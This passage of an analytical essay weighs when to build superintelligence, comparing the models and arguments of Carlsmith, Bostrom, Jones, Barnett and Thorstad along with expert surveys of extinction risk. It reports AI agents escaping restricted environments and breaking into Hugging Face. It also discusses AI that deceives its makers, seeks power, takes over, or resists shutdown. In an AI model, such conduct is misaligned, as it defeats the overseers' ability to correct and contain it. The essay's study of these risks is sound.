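Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström found this absurdly short. He had compared AI development to driving in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, and in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) he wrote that Amodei was offering to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he ought to stop the car.

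Häggström supposes, optimistically in his view, that once AI could improve itself, it would need six more generations to reach the critical level. Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days per generation would then add at most 12 weeks. The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would add much more, between a year and a year and a half, which is close to the extra time he asked for in September.

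Many people in the industry think voluntary steps will not be enough. In July more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the American government to help plan a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared a safety standard, and he wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority.

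Governments were less enthusiastic. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI.

### The objection from supporters of a ban

Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Carlsmith that developers should stop, but disagree with him about what researchers should do next. In a 2024 statement that Carlsmith quotes, MIRI said both men believed humanity should not attempt technical alignment "at its current level of cognitive ability". They would enhance human intelligence first, and doubt that practice on weak systems would carry over to much stronger ones.

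Research on present models could also bring the danger closer. A technique that shows researchers why a model makes mistakes might help them make it more honest, but it might equally help them make it more capable. Anthropic's 14-day rule raises the same problem because it still lets staff use the new model for safety and security research during the wait. Tech Trenches observes that the company itself decides where safety research ends and capabilities work begins.

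Carlsmith replies that waiting for enhanced humans would probably take too long, since he expects the wait to last more than a decade. He doubts that governments could keep a ban in force for several decades, mainly because secret research on better algorithms would be so hard to detect. If the ban is likely to end in a few years whether or not anyone is ready, researchers should spend those years on the systems that developers will build when it ends.

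He also considers a faster way to enhance people: copying a human brain in a computer and running many copies at high speed. He cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on this, so a large effort might speed it up considerably. But he thinks the technology is still far off and would depend on slow biological experiments even with AI's help. He expects developers could create capable AI researchers sooner, and he thinks it plausible enough that they could make those AIs safe. The enhanced humans might also eventually have to experiment on real AI systems, and then everyone would face the present problem again.

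Carlsmith sees no good grounds for high confidence that only a ban of several decades can save humanity, though he concedes that someone who had such confidence would have reason to work on a ban alone. He thinks technical work could make the difference in many realistic cases, with or without a slowdown, and can also strengthen the case for restraint. A government is more likely to act if researchers can show it a model that deceives its developers than if they can only argue that one might.

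His reply is stronger on the first half of the objection than on the second. Requiring approval at every level keeps the gap between a tested system and its successor small, so methods that worked on one are more likely to work on the next. But at some point developers must build the first system that could defeat them, and they can't find out beforehand what happens if they are wrong. A regulator can stop companies from using alignment findings to advance capabilities, but it can't stop a secret project from doing so. Carlsmith accepts that risk because he expects a total halt to be harder to maintain.

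### Which pessimism defeats this position

A low chance of success today makes waiting easier to justify, so it does not count against Carlsmith's position. If the chance is 5 per cent and the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, waiting thirty years is better than launching at once if research over that time raises the chance by more than about 0.15 percentage points in total.

The case for slowing down fails for anyone who believes research will never make superintelligence safe enough to approve. Suppose thirty years of work raise the chance of success only from 5 to 6 per cent. That is enough to justify the wait, but no sensible regulator would approve a launch. Conditional restraint would then become permanent relinquishment without anyone having chosen it, or last until somebody broke the rules. Someone who expects this does better to choose now between building and never building.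 Carlsmith thinks that deciding never to build superintelligence would be a serious mistake, and that restraint would be too imperfect to keep it from ever being built anyway.

Yudkowsky and Soares are less pessimistic than that, because they have hopes for enhanced researchers. They can therefore accept Carlsmith's case for delay but reject his plan for how to use the extra time.

Slowing down while research continues does worst if the research makes people confident without making AI safe. Suppose the best future is worth 1, a future with misaligned superintelligence is worth 0, and a future without superintelligence is worth 0.3. Suppose also that the chance of alignment will stay at 5 per cent whatever researchers do, but that they have a 60 per cent chance of persuading a regulator that they have succeeded. Conditional restraint is then worth 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.15, before subtracting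 anything for background risk. That is better than building at once, which is worth 0.05, but half as good as permanent relinquishment. Someone who fears this outcome should worry more about who can end the delay, and on what evidence, than about how long it lasts.

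## The case for building without a long delay

Disease, ageing and other misfortunes kill about 170,000 people a day, and Carlsmith accepts those deaths for the sake of a few years' delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks how long a delay would be best for people now alive, leaving out future generations. For most of the odds he considers, the best delay is less than ten years, and often it is zero.

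### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Bostrom points out that humanity is not safe if it refuses to build superintelligence. In answer to Yudkowsky and Soares, who say that everyone dies if anyone builds it, he says one could equally claim that everyone dies if nobody does. The choice therefore differs from Russian roulette, to which Yampolskiy and others have compared it, because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe. Bostrom instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without a bypass operation, the patient will probably live for some months, with a slowly rising risk of a fatal attack. The operation might kill him at once, but if it succeeds, he gains many years in better health.

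His simplest model compares launching immediately with never launching. People now alive have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). Bostrom assumes that superintelligence could keep everybody's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, so that people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

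(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97 per cent. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would be 98.6 per cent.

These limits depend on a cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life also became twice as good.

### How long to wait

People could also launch later, after research has made success more likely. Bostrom assumes that each year of research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of death now (1 in 40), m₁ the yearly chance after a successful launch (1 in 1,400), and k the rate at which the risk of a failed launch declines. Waiting longer raises life expectancy as long as that risk is above

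(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k).

This is Binder's rule, except that it uses an individual's chance of dying instead of civilisation's and adds a small benefit for the time people live while they wait. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, k is about 0.105 and people should launch when the risk reaches 19 per cent. That would take about nine years from a starting risk of 50 per cent, and eight months from 20 per cent.

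Bostrom then adds three complications. People may care less about distant years, life after a successful launch may be better as well as longer, and each extra year may matter less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. The table shows the best delay in some of his cases. Each column after the second keeps the assumptions of the column before it.

| Risk now, and its yearly fall | Counting years of life only | Discounting future years by 3% a year | Life afterwards is twice as good | Extra years matter less in a long life |
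|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, falling by 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
| 50%, falling by 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80%, falling by 10% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |
| 80%, falling by 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |
| 99%, falling by 1% | 35.5 years | 97 years | 48.3 years | 50.1 years |
| 50%, not falling | None | Never launch | None | None |
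| 80%, not falling | None | Never launch | Never launch | Never launch |
| 99%, not falling | Never launch | Never launch | Never launch | Never launch |

Discounting future years of life makes the largest difference. At 3 per cent a year, an average of 40 more years is worth about 18 years of life today, and an average of 1,400 is worth only about 33, because most of the extra centuries are far away. The highest risk worth taking in a choice between building now and never building therefore falls from 97 to 44 per cent. Bostrom's 97 per cent figure holds only for people who care as much about a year of life in the distant future as about next year.

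A better life after the launch is a reason to hurry, but only up to a point. Once that life is good enough, people mainly want the best chance of reaching it, which may mean waiting. With a 3 per cent discount rate and a risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, launching at a risk above about 34 per cent would be a mistake, however good life would be afterwards.

In a model that counts only expected years of life, a coin toss between doubling your remaining years and dying immediately is a fair bet. Few people would take it, so Bostrom includes diminishing returns, valuing each extra year less than the one before. This lengthens most of the delays slightly, but people still launch at a high risk. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, they launch when it is about 21 per cent.

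### When never launching is best

In the bottom row of the table, where the risk is 99 per cent and research does nothing to reduce it, people should never launch superintelligence under any of the four sets of assumptions shown. (They should launch even at this risk if life afterwards would be ten times as good and they did not discount the future, because the limit on acceptable risk in the simple model would be 99.7 per cent.) With a 3 per cent discount rate and no improvement in the quality of life, the same is true at a risk of 50 per cent. He calls this a corner case, but it matters here because it shows that relinquishment can be the right choice even for people who give future generations no weight, but only if they are pessimistic both about the present odds and about whether the odds will improve. If the risk were 99 per cent but fell by 10 per cent a year, they should launch in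 16 to 18 years at most.

Extremely slow progress in reducing the risk has almost the same result as no progress. If the risk starts at 99 per cent and falls by 0.1 per cent a year, the best delay is 58 years if people do not discount the future, and 825 years if they discount it at 3 per cent. At the death rate in Bostrom's model, only about nine people out of the eight billion now alive would still be living after 825 years, so for the rest this delay is the same as never building superintelligence.

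By this calculation, the pessimism of MIRI's leaders would also justify a long ban. If the risk is 99 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, the best delay is between 35 and 97 years. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest eighty years might be enough. Bostrom's recommendations differ from theirs mainly because he also considers much better odds and because most of his examples assume faster progress.

### Moving fast and pausing late

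Research may not reduce the risk at a steady rate. Until someone builds a system capable of becoming superintelligent, researchers can study only its predecessors. Once they have that system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects this to bring a "safety windfall", followed by slower progress once the easier problems are solved.

In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for the first three and a half months, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for the five years after that and 2 per cent from then on. Nearly half the risk disappears within 16 months. The best time to launch is usually at the end of one of these periods. If the system existed today, the best pause would be 16 months at an initial risk of 20 or 50 per cent, and a little over six years at 80 per cent or more.

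If the system were still ten years away and research reduced the risk by 5 per cent a year until then, a pause of 16 months would be best even if the risk today were 99 per cent. The launch would then have about a 31 per cent chance of killing everyone.

Bostrom finds that people should often try to build the system sooner, because a month of research is most useful just after the system exists. In a scenario where the system is twenty years away and the risk is 20 per cent, they would ideally have the system at once and then pause for 16 months. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei's view that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much supports pausing after the system exists, but Amodei uses it to argue for slowing down now.

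The advice depends on people being able to hold a finished system safely for months while they study it. Yudkowsky and Soares think a system that capable would escape or deceive its makers, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents, which were not superintelligent, got out of their restricted environments several times. The advice also requires developers to stop when stopping is least attractive. A commenter on LessWrong compared this to accelerating towards a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last second. Bostrom acknowledges that the leading company may be only a few months ahead, which would leave it little time to pause alone.

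He nevertheless thinks pausing early could do harm. If nothing bad had happened, people might decide the pause was pointless and refuse another when they needed it. Chips and algorithms might keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advanced in one dangerous leap when the pause ended. A short pause might also become permanent, because whoever was in charge could always find a reason to wait a little longer. Healthy, middle-aged officials would have less to lose from another delay than people who were old or sick, and by the time those officials were old, others like them would have taken over.

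The best delay also depends on how dangerous life is during the pause. If AI short of superintelligence helped people make weapons and the death rate doubled, the best pause at a risk of 80 per cent would shrink from six years to about two and a half. If medicine could cut the death rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds without the help of superintelligence, the best pause would be 18 years, or about 34 with a lower discount rate. A commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such medical progress is, although it could change his conclusion considerably. Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but thought progress had been slow so far. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he saw as another reason to pause late.

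### Who would want an early launch

The young and the old have conflicting interests, which averages don't show. Suppose the risk is 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, and people count only years of life. By Bostrom's formula, someone with ten years left should want a launch in about four months, while someone with sixty years left should want to wait nearly thirteen years. The sick and the poor also have less to lose from a failed launch, and Bostrom argues that a society which gives extra weight to its worst-off members should choose an earlier date.

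Bostrom considers an objection he calls the "full cup". On this view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living much longer adds little. This would favour a longer delay, because the old would gain little from a launch and the young could lose a normal lifespan. Bostrom replies that we think this way because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He notes that even today, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over in one study would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

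Most people also care about their families, but Bostrom expects the effects on when they want AI launched to roughly cancel out. A grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want an earlier one for hers.

### What the calculation leaves out

For a longtermist, the main limit of Bostrom's model is that it gives no value to anyone born later. He says so, and leaves the question of what would be best for future generations to later work. His argument in "Astronomical Waste" suggests that a much longer delay would be best for them if waiting made the launch safer.

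Even a little concern for later generations would change the result. One commenter recalculated the delays for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make the launch safer. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best delay rose from eight months to eleven years. The average person could still expect about 1,000 more years, down from 1,120, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19 to 6 per cent. An immediate launch was no longer the best choice in any of the cases in Bostrom's basic table.

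The same commenter made another objection, based on a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk in his model can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. The model therefore treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97 per cent of people, with 1,400 more years for the rest. The commenter argued that most people would find the second outcome monstrous, yet anyone who cares at all about future generations should think the first is worse, because the second leaves about 240 million survivors who could have descendants.

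Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy at risks up to 97 per cent, not that such a risk is acceptable. He also thought there might be a moral difference between killing a random part of the population and allowing technology to advance, and noted that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. These are good reasons to reject the second bargain, but they don't answer the commenter's point about the first, because the model counts a disaster that humanity survives the same as one that it does not.

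The commenter also pointed out that launching at high risk can be optimal in Bostrom's more detailed models too. If a 50 per cent risk fell by 5 per cent a year, people who counted only years of life would launch once it reached 32 per cent.

The model also treats failure as a quick death, but a failed launch might leave people alive in misery. If that misery would last as long as the good future and be as bad as that future would be good, the highest acceptable risk in the simple model would fall from 97 to about 49 per cent.

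Häggström, the mathematician who compared AI development to driving in fog, makes a broader complaint in *Full speed ahead!* He accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", in which someone lets a bold claim spread but retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim here is that society should hurry, and the modest one is that hurrying follows from a particular moral view. Häggström holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish the analysis based on that view first and postpone the one that counts future people.

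In reply to similar criticism on LessWrong, Bostrom said he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view. He said it might be part of a more plausible view, as one faction in a "moral parliament" where several theories share the votes. When a commenter predicted that people would quote the paper loosely to support acceleration, Bostrom admitted this was plausible.

Häggström also argues that people care about more than how long and how pleasantly they live. He expects that people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, and that they would not name 95 per cent, or even 1 per cent. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent.

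Replying to a related objection, Bostrom pointed out that a patient normally decides whether to have an operation, and that a risk analysis can help him. He said the same analysis can be useful whoever ought to make the decision about AI. That is true, but eight billion people would have to undergo this operation together, and they would not all choose the same date. Averaging across them does not settle whether someone with ten years left to live may impose a 48 per cent risk on someone with sixty.

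### How much risk is worth taking for wealth

Bostrom's high tolerance for risk comes mostly from the prospect of longer lives. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks when people should let AI progress continue. He imagines a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. The answer depends above all on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

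A simplified version shows why. Let h be the yearly risk of extinction, T the number of years that the AI runs, c the consumption people have reached by then, and u(c) the value of living at that level. If the planner cares only about the life people will have afterwards, she chooses T to maximise

e^(−hT) × u(c).

She should run the AI for another year if that year's growth would increase the value of life by a larger fraction than h. Suppose h is 1 per cent a year, growth is 10 per cent a year, and people already consume ten times the amount that makes life barely worth living. If value rises with the logarithm of consumption (θ = 1), she should run the AI for 77 years, even though it would have a 54 per cent chance of causing extinction in that time. At θ = 2, she should stop after about a year, at a total risk of 1 per cent. If value rises in proportion to consumption above the minimum,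 she should never stop, which makes extinction certain eventually.

Jones also considers an AI that reduces death rates, and according to Bostrom's summary, this greatly increases the total risk the planner should tolerate. The value of additional wealth falls faster than the value of additional years of life. At θ = 2, the earlier example implies that someone with ten times the minimum should accept a risk of at most 10 per cent for unlimited wealth. If success would also double her remaining years, and she valued every year equally, she should accept up to 55 per cent. A planner who would take little risk for growth may therefore still take large risks for medicine.

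Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, extends Jones's model to include economic growth without AI and the possibility that pausing or investing in safety reduces the risk. Both changes should make the planner more careful, because AI adds less if people would get richer anyway, and she can have much of the growth later at a lower risk if a pause makes AI safer.

In August 2025, Houlden announced that an error in his code had affected his table of the best pauses. The code had searched for the best choice only among similar ones, and the corrected results included some cases where a pause was worthwhile. Such a search can easily miss a useful pause, because a short pause may be worse than none even when a longer one would be better than both.

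### Barnett's argument from unpredictability and use

Bostrom leaves future generations out of his analysis to see what follows. Barnett thinks they should get little weight in decisions about AI because nobody can predict how today's choices will affect them. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over twenty or thirty years, even with plenty of data, so Barnett finds it implausible that anyone could know the effects of an AI policy over billions of years. We can predict much more reliably that faster medical progress would help people alive now.

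He argues that anyone who justifies a delay by its effects on the far future must show that it makes a permanent difference, since it may only postpone AI taking control from humans. A commenter, Denkenberger, replied that this would defeat the longtermist argument for delay only if humans were certain to lose control eventually. Even a 1 per cent chance of keeping control would leave an enormous amount at stake if the future would be much better with humans in control.

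The long-term effects of extinction are also easier to predict than those of most policies. A forecaster may not know what people will want from their houses in 2100, but she can be sure that an extinct species will have no descendants. Barnett also replies that AI successors might carry on civilisation, but that argument depends on how valuable their future would be, not on unpredictability.

The benefits Barnett emphasises are also uncertain. Another commenter, Charlie Guthmann, argued that even if AI could invent new drugs instantly, they would still take at least seven years to win approval, and that someone who claims ignorance about the harms cannot treat the benefits as guaranteed. If regulators and factories would hold up new medicines anyway, a short delay in AI might cause fewer deaths than Barnett fears.

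Barnett's other main argument is that technologies become safe through use. Aircraft, lifts, electrical systems and anaesthesia improved because people used them widely, found out what went wrong and corrected it in later versions. He thinks AI is following the same path, since language models have become better at doing what users want and more reliable at following their safety rules. He sees no evidence that this good behaviour is an elaborate deception. He thinks a halt would mostly interrupt this learning.

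Engineers could learn from air crashes because each crash harmed relatively few people. As in Kurzweil's example of computer viruses, learning from failures works if serious failures begin small. The break-in at Hugging Face, six months after Barnett wrote, was serious but limited, and OpenAI changed its safeguards afterwards. It also showed that agents could do serious damage that nobody had asked for, which makes the good behaviour of ordinary chatbots less reassuring.

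Learning from use takes time, too. The commenter titotal agrees that society adapts to technology as it spreads, but pointed out that adapting is harder when change is very fast. The benefit of learning from use is therefore a reason to let people use each generation of AI, but not a reason to hurry to build the next one. Carlsmith's approval at every level would leave more time for the learning that Barnett wants.

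Barnett also doubts that caution is the natural default. He can think of no historical case in which slowing down before a major change clearly proved right, and he doubts that Britain would have done better to restrain the Industrial Revolution. Since governments would have to use coercion to slow AI down, he prefers to start from a presumption of liberty.

Even so, he would accept some delays. He says that waiting one year to reduce the risk of extinction by ten percentage points would clearly be worthwhile, but that waiting ten years to reduce it by one point would not, because nearly a billion people who might otherwise have lived much longer would die.

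Both judgements are reasonable if only people now alive count. Carlsmith's figure for individuals implies that a year of delay sets them back by the equivalent of at most about three-quarters of a percentage point. Barnett's first delay would gain far more than that per year, and his second far less. A longtermist should judge the second differently. If she puts the background risk at 0.1 per cent a year and the chance of alignment at 10 per cent, waiting ten years would lose her only about a tenth of a point, so she should accept that wait to gain a full point.

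Barnett, however, expects a delay to achieve less than that. He thinks AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction, and that waiting would do little to reduce the risk. Someone who shared all his values but expected each year of research to lower the risk by two percentage points should want to slow down.

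## How likely alignment is, and whether waiting improves the odds

Barnett thinks the danger is low and doubts that waiting would reduce it, and each view needs its own evidence. Researchers have published many estimates of how likely disaster is, but hardly any estimates of how fast a delay would reduce the risk.

### What researchers estimate

AI Impacts, the group for which Katja Grace wrote her essay on slowing down, ran the most recent large survey. In December 2024 it emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published the year before at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that about one in ten replied, and that AI Impacts published its analysis of 1,580 responses in September 2026.

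The most quoted question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer rose from 5 per cent in the 2023 survey to 10 per cent, and the mean rose from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. When AI Impacts pooled the answers to three versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

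These averages hide wide disagreement. Of the 1,321 researchers who answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90 per cent gave answers from 0 to 70 per cent, as Kauk (2026) notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. The answers also depend on who replies. The audience at a Harvard University event on the subject gave an average of 50.5 per cent to a nearly identical question beforehand, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Those people had chosen to attend, and some researchers may also have answered the AI Impacts survey because the subject worried them. But AI Impacts thinks its sample contains too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less.

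A survey's wording can matter as much as its sample. The researchers' median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042. When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the median was 2098. These similar questions produced answers 56 years apart, so nobody should treat the difference between a 10 and a 15 per cent chance of extinction as meaningful.

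None of these figures can be used directly in the break-even formula, which requires the chance of success if somebody builds superintelligence. A respondent may give a low probability of disaster because she doubts that anyone will ever build it. If she puts the probability of disaster at 10 per cent and thinks there is an even chance that somebody will build superintelligence, she must put the probability of disaster at 20 per cent if it is built, assuming that weaker AI could not cause a disaster. She probably also expects alignment research to continue until it is built, so she might give much worse odds for a launch today.

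With an 80 per cent chance of success, never building superintelligence is better only if a future without it is worth more than four-fifths as much as the best future. The median researcher's estimate therefore gives little support for giving up superintelligence permanently, but it could justify a long delay if research would reduce the risk in the meantime.

Other surveys use broader terms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, but their examples of catastrophe were more than a million deaths or a loss of over $100 billion, both of which humanity would survive. In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers whether a self-improving system might pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai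 mare risc al AI* reports that 30 per cent found this very plausible and another 33 per cent somewhat plausible. Depending on the researcher, "plausible" could mean a 5 per cent risk or one that is more likely than not.

### What people close to the technology say

Several well-known researchers gave estimates in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) adds estimates from Geoffrey Irving and Marcus Williams, and The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* gives one from Neel Nanda. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the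 methods behind today's AI, gave his to the BBC, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The table's two extremes come from a second-hand list in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which warns that people use "doom" to mean different things.

| Person | Estimated risk | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% | "Doom", with no single definition |
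| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction, with no date |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction within ten years |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Extinction, with no date |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | Extinction within ten years |
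| Yann LeCun | Below 0.01% | "Doom", with no single definition |

*The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Paul Christiano at 46 per cent. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", though he gave no new figure.

These people know the technology well, but journalists tend to quote those with something alarming to say. Irving and Nanda spoke in a series of interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research, which found its speakers through its own contacts. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that the speakers are not representative and that safety team members are overrepresented.

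Hubinger, Nanda, Hinton and the median researcher all put the risk at about 10 per cent, but their agreement would be stronger evidence if they had calculated the figure independently. Hinton said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. Kauk put the survey question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. He thinks the answers probably reflected what people had written, since 18 per cent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. People may also be repeating a round number they have heard from others.

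### Whether theory supports near-certain failure

Yudkowsky and Soares base their pessimism on an argument rather than on surveys. They claim that training will give AI goals nobody intended, and that the AI will take control of the world's resources to achieve them. The second claim relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that power, resources and survival are useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will seek them.

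In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes how much follows from this idea. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To show that AI would disempower humanity, one has to show that it would want power enough, and care little enough about people, to accept that result.

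Ordinary misalignment would not be enough to cause a catastrophe. Thorstad points out that an AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. A catastrophe would require an AI that cared far too little about human disempowerment, or valued something else enough to outweigh that concern. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that people already treat orangutans this way.

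Thorstad doubts that training would produce goals like these in a very capable system. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that gave everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would do this, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He argues that language models understand human morality well enough not to take a badly worded goal so literally.

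This is good evidence that an AI can know what people want, but weaker evidence that it would act on that knowledge. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face could presumably have explained why that was wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to understand human values and still pursue something else.

Some researchers have tried to prove that most agents would seek power. In a model by Alexander Turner and colleagues, an agent with most possible sets of values does best by keeping its options open, and therefore by avoiding shutdown. Suppose that an agent can end up in any of 100 permanent states, only one of which is shutdown. If each state is equally likely to be the one it values most, there is a 1 per cent chance that it would choose shutdown.

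Thorstad replies by replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless activities, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland had 9,900 states, the same reasoning would give the agent a 99 per cent chance of choosing to enter it. It would be remarkable if developers could make AI safe so easily. More probably, the number of possible goals of each kind is weak evidence of which goals a trained system will have.

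The same problem affects Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that very few of the goals training could produce would keep people flourishing. There are many more ways to rob an old lady than to help her across the street, but most people are not robbers. The chance of getting good goals depends on how strongly training favours them. Yudkowsky and Soares make a separate argument about that, based on evolution and sucralose.

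Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, defend instrumental convergence against similar objections. They argue that taking control would greatly benefit an AI with open-ended goals, and that an AI far superior to people could do it with little effort or risk. They also expect AI to be good at planning, because planning is useful for so many tasks, and they think a good planner would notice how useful power is. However, they claim only that the argument is credible, and think that establishing it would require extensive empirical evidence.

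### Whether people could switch it off

If people could always switch off a misbehaving AI, they could survive a mistake in its goals. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has shown that, under certain assumptions, an agent will try to prevent shutdown when it prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the agent's preferences may change when somebody asks it to stop. His dog, for example, wants to eat something it has found in the street but drops it when told to. Likewise, an AI that was urgently asked to shut down would learn that people think it may be about to cause a disaster, which would give it a new reason to stop if it cared about people.

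But an AI that did not care about people would learn only that they were about to interfere. Thorstad acknowledges that someone could defend Thornley's conclusion by assuming that AI would be indifferent to people, and asks for evidence of this. His objection therefore depends on whether training can give a superintelligence enough concern for people.

Another proof assumes that every set of values consistent with an AI's training is equally likely. Thorstad thinks this is implausible for modern systems, which learn general ideas such as theft and apply them to new cases. A model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Pessimists agree that AI generalises, but doubt that it will generalise correctly once it has the power to take over, a situation it cannot have faced during training.

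Thorstad's papers show that some leading arguments for catastrophe depend on assumptions their supporters have not established, though he does not show that those assumptions are false. Someone who put the chance of doom at 99 per cent because of these arguments should become less certain, but has no grounds for lowering the estimate to 1 per cent.

### How self-doubt limits pessimism

Suppose a pessimist is 90 per cent confident in an argument that gives alignment a 1 per cent chance. She thinks that if the argument is wrong, the chance is 80 per cent. Her overall estimate should be

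0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.089,

or about 9 per cent. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that she is mistaken. To bring her estimate down to 2 per cent, she would have to be almost 99 per cent confident in the argument.

This can change her decision. If misaligned AI would leave nothing of value and a future without superintelligence would be worth a twentieth of the best one, she should prefer permanent relinquishment at a 1 per cent chance of alignment. At 9 per cent, she should prefer building to permanent relinquishment, though she may have good reason to wait first.

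Optimists should make the same adjustment. If someone is 90 per cent confident in a view that gives alignment a 99 per cent chance, and thinks the chance is 20 per cent if that view is wrong, his overall estimate should be about 91 per cent. This raises his estimate of the risk from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent.

A pessimist may reply that she has several independent arguments, any one of which, if correct, would reduce the chance of alignment to 1 per cent. If she has three and is 90 per cent confident in each, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a thousand. Her overall estimate is then about 1.1 per cent, so her doubts about each argument barely raise it.

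This reply works only if the arguments could fail separately. Suppose all three depend on one premise that has a 5 per cent chance of being false. Even if she is still 90 per cent confident in each argument, her estimate cannot fall much below 5 per cent, however many arguments she adds that depend on the same premise.

Many arguments for doom share the premise that a misaligned AI would take over, which Thorstad questions. MIRI's leaders also point to rivalry and haste among developers, but this isn't a separate reason for pessimism, because careless developers would cause this kind of catastrophe only if that premise were true. The steps in Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument don't independently support its conclusion either, because the argument needs every step to be true.

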